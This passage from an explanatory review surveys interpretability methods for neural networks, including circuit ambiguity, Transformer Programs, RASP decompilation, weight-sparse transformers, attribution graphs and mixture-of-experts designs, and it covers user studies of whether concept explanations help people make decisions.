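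Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Reading each unit in those circuits as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", gave an average of 535.8 consistent explanations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. For example, XOR can be computed as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". These programs always give the same answer but calculate different intermediate values.

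Starting from a program did not remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate programs with interchange interventions, and both matched the network perfectly. The programs fitted it in a total of 159 different ways.

Widening the networks' hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

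All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. They also ask whether the problem matters, since an explanation of a network might be useful without being the only one. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

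That answer seems reasonable if the explanations agree on what matters for the user's purpose. They may not agree when a developer wants to remove a behaviour, because deleting a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour may achieve nothing if another circuit can take its place. It is therefore useful to also test whether the rest of the network fails to produce the behaviour without the circuit. This would rule out some of the 85 circuits but would not settle how to interpret the rest.

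### Transformers that convert to code

Researchers can avoid choosing between thousands of readings by training a network that has a fixed translation into code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) introduced transformers of this kind. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains how they work.

An ordinary transformer mixes all its information in one hidden state. A Transformer Program instead reserves separate slots for each variable, and each variable has a limited number of possible values. Suppose the variables are the current letter, which can be a, b or c, and its position, which can be 1, 2 or 3. The letter b in position 3 becomes

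(0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1)

Each part of the network uses a switch to select the variables it reads. A switch set to (1, 0) selects the letter, and one set to (0, 1) selects the position. Training adjusts the probability of each choice. After training, the developer fixes the choices and prints the network as a program, which ordinary code-analysis tools can help debug.

Transformer Programs learned several artificial and real tasks, but they did worse on longer inputs, and their solutions were often needlessly long. *Learning Transformer Programs* also acknowledges that the code can be complicated and unintuitive. A person may therefore be unable to follow the program, even though the fixed translation guarantees that it describes the network.

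### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) recovers programs from transformers trained in the usual way. RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging what they contain.

The method first translates the whole network into a version of RASP. The translation is exact if a simple linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its hidden states. The result is unreadable because it has a separate variable for every path through the layers. A four-layer network trained to find the most frequent letter in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every part that makes little difference to the output and replaces the remaining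 tables of numbers with simple operations where it can. This reduced the program to three lines, and a one-layer network trained on the same task gave an equivalent program.

The short program calculates each letter's share of the string so far. For "abbcb", the shares are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c. The program uses them directly as scores, so b scores highest. Another network had learned to copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice. Its program first records, at each position, which symbol came just before. To continue a copy of "kmp" after writing "m", it finds the position preceded by "m" and writes the symbol there, "p". Researchers had already found the same pattern, called an induction head, in real language models.

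Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

| Type of task | Network coped with longer inputs | Program recovered | Network did not cope | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
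| Formal languages, such as matching brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The pattern makes sense because a short general rule works at any length, while a collection of special cases may not. It also means the method works best on networks that have learned something simple. A program that agrees with a network on 90% of inputs may still differ from it on the cases an auditor most wants to know about. Retraining the network or changing how strongly the method favours short programs can also produce a different program, although the results are often similar.

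Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data are too varied. They suggest a model may contain short programs for particular tasks, and leave the search for them to future work.

### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI take a less restrictive approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They let the network learn freely, except that after every training step they keep only the largest weights in each table and set the rest, which are most of the weights, to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and is less likely to mix unrelated tasks.

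They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. They also ran the additional test that the XOR example calls for, deleting the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Performance dropped sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

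The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. That second signal determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person could inspect them all.

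Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. This method is flawed because two opening brackets among 10 tokens and one among 5 both give an average of 0.2. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did, even with the complete network running. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

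The bracket result is unusually convincing because the explanation predicted failures on inputs not used to find it. There is no particular reason to expect such predictions from a mapping trained to pass interchange tests. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the surviving individual weights have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

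Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they do not expect the approach to produce frontier models. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They fully explained only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit is also much less tidy than the simplified account of it. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of that account add another 1,217.

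A sparse model might still help to explain an ordinary one. The researchers trained the two together with "bridges", which translate hidden states from one model to the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent that change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where it had been about to write a double one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are early results for small models, but they suggest that researchers could save computation by training a sparse partner only for an important type of behaviour, such as deception.

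### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trace computations in existing large models. They use transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step in the computation as well as the information present at one point. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute directly to several later layers.

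An analyst runs the model on one prompt, keeps the attention pattern from that run fixed, and calculates how much each active feature adds to later features. With attention fixed, these contributions are linear, so the analyst can add them up like the concept contributions in the email filter.

For example, a model might have to complete "The currency of the country whose capital is Oslo is the". If it works in two steps, it should first identify Norway and then recall the krone. The figures below are invented.

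| Source | Activity × connection | Contribution to the logit for "krone" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for Norway | 2.0 × 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Feature for naming a currency | 1.0 × 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature for Oslo, directly | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Not explained by any feature | – | 0.4 |

A second set of connections would show that the feature for Oslo activates the one for Norway. This graph supports the two-step account, because most of the score passes through Norway. If the direct contribution from Oslo had been 2.4 and the one from Norway 0.2, the model would mainly have associated the city directly with the currency. The analyst can test the graph by replacing the Norway feature with one for Japan. If the two-step account is right, the model will then answer "yen".

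Gao, Rajaram and colleagues note that the method has produced circuits for a variety of behaviours in commercial models, which their own method cannot do. They also identify several weaknesses. The graphs do not fully explain why attention moves information from one word to another, because the calculation takes the attention pattern as given. In the Oslo example, the graph could show that information about Norway reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it there. Kamath and colleagues later made some progress by tracing attention as well, but the results were seldom simple.

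The connections are also too noisy to give one clear map of the whole model, so analysts must draw a new graph for each prompt. A graph for Oslo and the krone does not show that the model handles Lima and the sol in the same way. Finally, the circuit may partly reflect the transcoder instead of the model, because a transcoder only approximates the layers it replaces. The transcoder's features need the same checks as those of a sparse autoencoder.

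### Are mixture-of-experts models modular?

Many large language models already contain separate components that sound like modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses between them. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's hidden state **h** and converts the scores into probabilities *p*. Only the experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

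output = Σ *p*ᵢ Eᵢ(**h**)

Suppose a layer has four experts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and uses the two most probable. It adds 0.6 times the first expert's output to 0.3 times the second's and skips the others. Skipping experts saves computing power, so the model can have many more weights than it uses for any one token. This selection also leaves an exact record of which experts ran.

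That record resembles the trace of a modular network, but the experts have numbers instead of jobs. In their survey of explanations by design, Gao, Meng and colleagues point out that developers usually train routers to spread the work evenly, not to give each expert a recognisable role. A common penalty for uneven use is

*N* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ the share of tokens sent to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ the average probability the router gives it. With two experts, an even split gives 2 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 1. Suppose instead that one expert handled legitimate emails, which make up 90% of the total, and the other handled fraudulent ones. If the router were certain every time, the penalty would be 2 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.64. Training would therefore push against the division that a person would find easiest to understand. Human categories are rarely the same size, so this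 pressure is common.

The router also makes a new choice for each token at each such layer, so a short email can involve thousands of choices, and no single expert has to deal with a whole task. Gao, Meng and colleagues cite studies in which routing varied systematically from layer to layer, and in which changing the routing changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. These findings show that the choice of expert matters, but not that an expert's function can be described.

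Some developers build categories into the router. Task-Based MoE and THOR-MoE give the router information about the task, and Apollo-MoE groups experts by language family. People can then tell why the router chose a particular expert, but the expert itself may still be as hard to understand as any other network. For example, they may know that an expert handles Finnish and related languages but not how it forms a sentence.

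MoE-X is designed to simplify the inside of each expert. It replaces the smooth function that ordinary experts apply to their units with ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. For an input of −1, a common smooth function gives about −0.16, so the unit still slightly affects the output, whereas ReLU gives 0. Having fewer active units leaves an analyst less to examine and makes unrelated features less likely to overlap.

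MONET instead makes the experts so small and numerous that each might handle only one feature. Storing hundreds of thousands of separate networks would take too much memory, so MONET assembles them from shared parts. For example, combining each of 512 first halves with each of 512 second halves gives 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts. The experts resemble a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but the model uses them to compute its output, so there is no reconstruction error.

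Having so many experts makes routing harder to train, and some may hardly ever be used. It also means that researchers have to name a very large number of small modules instead of a few large ones. Gao, Meng and colleagues note that most designs of this type, including MONET, have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

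## Where are these explanations used, and do they help people decide?

Most of the systems described so far are research prototypes. One medical device with a similar design is in routine use, but it makes its diagnosis without a doctor reading any explanation first. The evidence on whether explanations help people therefore comes mainly from experiments, and the measured benefits are modest.

### An eye-screening device and a protein model

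IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, it has a separate detector for each of several kinds of lesion that doctors already treat as signs of the disease. The detectors resemble modules because each has a named job, and they resemble concepts because each looks for something a specialist could recognise.

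The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the device in April 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. In trials with 900 patients, the device detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. The manufacturer reports deploying it in more than 1,000 clinics.

Named detectors can help specialists trace errors. For example, the device was better at clearing healthy people over 65 than younger ones. The trial report suggests this is likely because younger people more often have a highly reflective membrane in the eye that can look like exudates, one of the signs of diabetic swelling. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* explains that the device makes the diagnosis without human oversight,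 so its success is not evidence that such explanations improve anyone's decisions.

Protein design is at an earlier stage. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the drug company Genentech and elsewhere trained models of up to 3 billion parameters that treat a protein as text and its amino acids as tokens. The models have 718 named concepts, including electric charge and how strongly the protein repels water. A designer blanks out some amino acids and changes a concept's value, and the model fills the gaps. As in Steerling-8B, an unnamed part of the model carries information that the named concepts leave out.

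The researchers tested this on siltuximab, an approved antibody drug with a large water-repelling patch, a feature that tends to make antibodies less soluble. By changing at most five amino acids, the model reduced the calculated water repellence more than all but one of the methods they compared it with. These results come from calculations, not laboratory tests, so the model is a research prototype.

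The model's weights also matched known chemistry, with negative weights for electric charge on acidic amino acids and positive weights on basic ones. The researchers deliberately trained a faulty version that could barely learn one of the concepts. Its weights for that concept were close to zero, which correctly indicated that changing the concept would have no effect. This suggests the weights could help with debugging, although the researchers already knew where the fault was. Proteins also suit this approach unusually well because software can calculate many of their properties exactly, which it can't do for a concept like whether an email puts time pressure on its reader.

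Knab and colleagues list further research on concept bottlenecks for skin lesions, chest X-rays and satellite images used to estimate plant biomass. They note that user studies are still rare, and that many test whether concept names make sense to people, not whether people can use the explanations to make decisions or find faults.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test of people's decisions described here, with 705 participants across two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. The email model was the six-concept bottleneck from the first section, and the bird model also used six concepts, such as "striped chest".

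The researchers randomly assigned participants to four levels of support. The first group had no help, and the second saw only the model's label. The third also saw six boxes, coloured blue for concepts the model had detected and grey for the rest. The fourth could also click a box to switch a concept on or off and see whether the label changed. Everyone judged ten items, eight of which the model got right, and participants were not told during the task whether their own answers were correct.

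| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. On birds, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, while the label alone was not. However, neither concept version differed significantly from the label alone, so the study does not establish that concepts helped more than the label did.

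A participant who accepted all of the model's predictions would have scored 80%. The groups shown concepts scored only two or three percentage points higher, and people without help scored lower. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having access to a fairly accurate model.

The strongest evidence that concepts help people decide comes from the emails the model got wrong. People who saw only the label judged 55% of these emails correctly, while those who also saw fixed concepts judged 68% correctly. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the bird study found no significant difference of this kind.

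Some of the email concepts were also unreliable. In a test on 1,000 emails, the model detected 94% of those labelled as urgent but only 24% of those that asked for a reply and 7% of those that asked the recipient to open an attachment. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from a grey box for "attachment interaction", although the model's verdicts were still usually right. When two of the researchers checked the concepts by hand, they initially agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails, so even careful readers can disagree about these concepts.

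The email task was also somewhat artificial. Bogani and colleagues removed the senders' addresses because a suspicious address is a strong clue that the six concepts do not cover. This made the concepts' effect easier to measure, but people reading real emails would also see the address.

### Did editing the concepts help?

Participants were more likely to edit a concept when the model had got it wrong. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%. On birds, people were right 88% of the time when they had edited at least one concept and 79% when they had not. On emails, editing made no significant difference to accuracy.

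About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy in the bird study's editable-concepts group rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly better than with the label alone (*p* = 0.049).

That result is difficult to interpret because the people who edited had chosen to do so. The two figures imply that those who never edited scored about 77%. They may have done worse because they missed the benefit of editing, or because they were less interested in the task. The label-only group presumably also included uninterested people, but it had no edit button to identify them, so they stayed in the comparison. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, and removing people from only one of them undid that.

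Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement on emails. Their detailed results weaken this argument. For emails, the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts were 1.65 times those with no support, and the ratio rose to 2.04 after the exclusion. So people who used the boxes seem to have been better at judging emails too, even though they did no better on the emails where they made edits. One would expect this if more careful people were more likely to try the boxes.

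A more convincing experiment would require everyone in one group to edit the concepts, or at least confirm each one, before answering. It would compare that whole group with a group that had only the label.

Interaction may also have made people slightly more sceptical. In both studies, participants who had edited concepts were less convinced than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, though overall trust did not differ significantly. Some scepticism is reasonable towards a model that is wrong one time in five, but mistakes in the concepts can also lead people to reject a correct prediction. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people showed this tendency when the concepts were fixed but not when they could edit them.

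Bogani and colleagues conclude from the two studies that concept bottlenecks help most when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts and actively use the model. This is plausible, but the bird task was both less familiar than the email task and based on clearer concepts, so comparing the two cannot show which of these conditions made the difference.

### Card players and skin specialists

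A smaller experiment also found more support for showing concepts than for letting people edit them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Some had an accurate model and others a less accurate one, and both models used concepts such as the total value of the player's cards.

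With the accurate model, players made the best move 91.0% of the time when they saw concepts and 84.6% when they saw only the advice. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The improvement from concepts was significant (*p* = 0.042), but only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give *p* = 0.084. Players who edited concepts did not do significantly better than those who did not, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit them did so.

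Players agreed with the model more often when they edited its concepts. They chose the move it recommended, before or after their edits, 86.7% of the time when they had changed a concept and 77.1% when they had not. Since accuracy did not clearly improve, Furby and colleagues warn that editing can make people trust a model too much.

They found the opposite pattern among 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions. The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 81.8% of cases where they left the concepts unchanged and 65.6% of cases where they changed one. The model was right about 70% of the photographs, so Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped the experts trust it about as much as its accuracy warranted. But the disagreement may have come before the editing, since a doctor who already disagrees with a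 diagnosis has more reason to change concepts.

The experts' diagnoses were about equally accurate with edits (78.6%) and without them (78.0%). Both figures are higher than the accuracy of the model alone, but no group worked without the model, so the experiment cannot show whether the model helped the experts.

The study also provides a check on the simulated corrections by Koh and colleagues, which usually made their models more accurate. In the skin study, real people's edits generally made the concepts at least as accurate as before but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. In blackjack, edits helped only the less accurate model. One reason may be that people were often exploring instead of correcting. The interface had sliders, and Furby and colleagues classified only 83 of the 243 blackjack edits as straightforward corrections. Real users may therefore not produce the gains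 seen in simulations.

### Clear steps and predictable failures

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the clearer steps of their modular network, Stack-NMN, helped people predict when it would fail. Evaluators saw the steps that either Stack-NMN or MAC, a network without separate modules, took to answer questions about pictures. Some rated how clear the steps were, from 1 to 4. In a second test, evaluators predicted whether the network's answer was right without seeing the answer. Half the answers were right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

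| System | Clarity | Correct predictions of success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained with correct programs | 3.47 | 54.5% (± 6.9) |
| Stack-NMN, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% (± 6.7) |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% (± 6.9) |

The version with the clearest steps was the hardest to predict, and evaluators' results for it were compatible with guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that this version learned to imitate the programs in its training data, which look sensible to people, without always solving the problem that way. The ranges for the two versions overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The result is still a good reason not to use clarity ratings to measure understanding. Even with the best version, people were wrong about more than a third of the answers.

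### How many concepts can people use?

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading people. They cite *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested how people cope with longer lists. The 125 participants, recruited online, marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in photographs and predicted which of four kinds of scene a model would output. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each kind of scene instead of concepts.

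| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Longer lists of concepts took people more time and led them to miss more concepts, without helping them predict the model's behavior. Even a list of 8 concepts had only a small advantage over examples, and people could use the examples more quickly.

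Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants how many concepts they would prefer, after explaining that longer lists matched the model's outputs more often. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers therefore recommend an upper limit of 32. This limit reflects participants' stated preferences, but their ability to recognise concepts had already dropped between 8 and 16. A developer who wants people to check every concept should probably stay well below 32.

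A short list of concepts is not enough if the concepts are hard to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts and compared them with models that recognised the classes those concepts were meant to explain. The median score on a measure of precision was 2.3% for bird concepts and 65.9% for bird species. In photographs of rooms, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the concepts "toilet" and "shower" scored 39.9% and 18.8%. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it is doubtful that it first found a toilet and then inferred a bathroom.

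The classifiers used features from a network trained on other images, so a network trained specifically on the concepts might recognize them more accurately. But the concepts can be hard for people to recognize too, and a user who cannot tell whether a sparrow has a "warm-colored eyebrow" cannot check or correct that part of the explanation.

### Thousands of concepts and longer programs

Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, about a thousand times the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. It uses at most 32 of them per prediction, which matches that limit, but each prediction covers only one token. A 100-token answer could therefore involve 3,200 named contributions, plus up to 12,800 from unnamed concepts. If a reader needed 46 seconds for every 32 named concepts, as people did with the photographs, checking the named contributions alone would take about 77 minutes.

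The estimate gives only a sense of scale, because real readers would skip words like "of" and judging photographs is a different task. A tool could also add up each concept's contributions across the answer and show the largest few. Someone would need to test whether this summary leaves out concepts that matter, especially when the answer is wrong.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on how well people check a language model's written steps. In the study, 125 people looked for errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and many contained a deliberate mistake. Each person saw the reasoning in one of four formats: ordinary text, lines of a program, a diagram, or a version with coloured highlights, a summary and buttons to move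 through the steps.

| Format | Errors detected | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The program format helped, but most of its advantage over ordinary text may have come from the interface, since text with similar features was only about two points behind. The study also used short problems in which every step was visible and could be checked with school mathematics, so it is weak evidence about programs with dozens of steps or steps that call another neural network.

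The human tests of Atlas, the concept library behind Steerling-8B, checked only its word lists and names. They did not test whether people make better decisions when they see the concepts than when they see only the model's answer. That would take an experiment like the one with emails, in which some of the answers are wrong and one group sees no concepts. In the email experiment, people who saw six concepts were 13 percentage points better at handling the model's mistakes. The Atlas tests don't measure how much of that advantage would remain with a library of 33,732 concepts.
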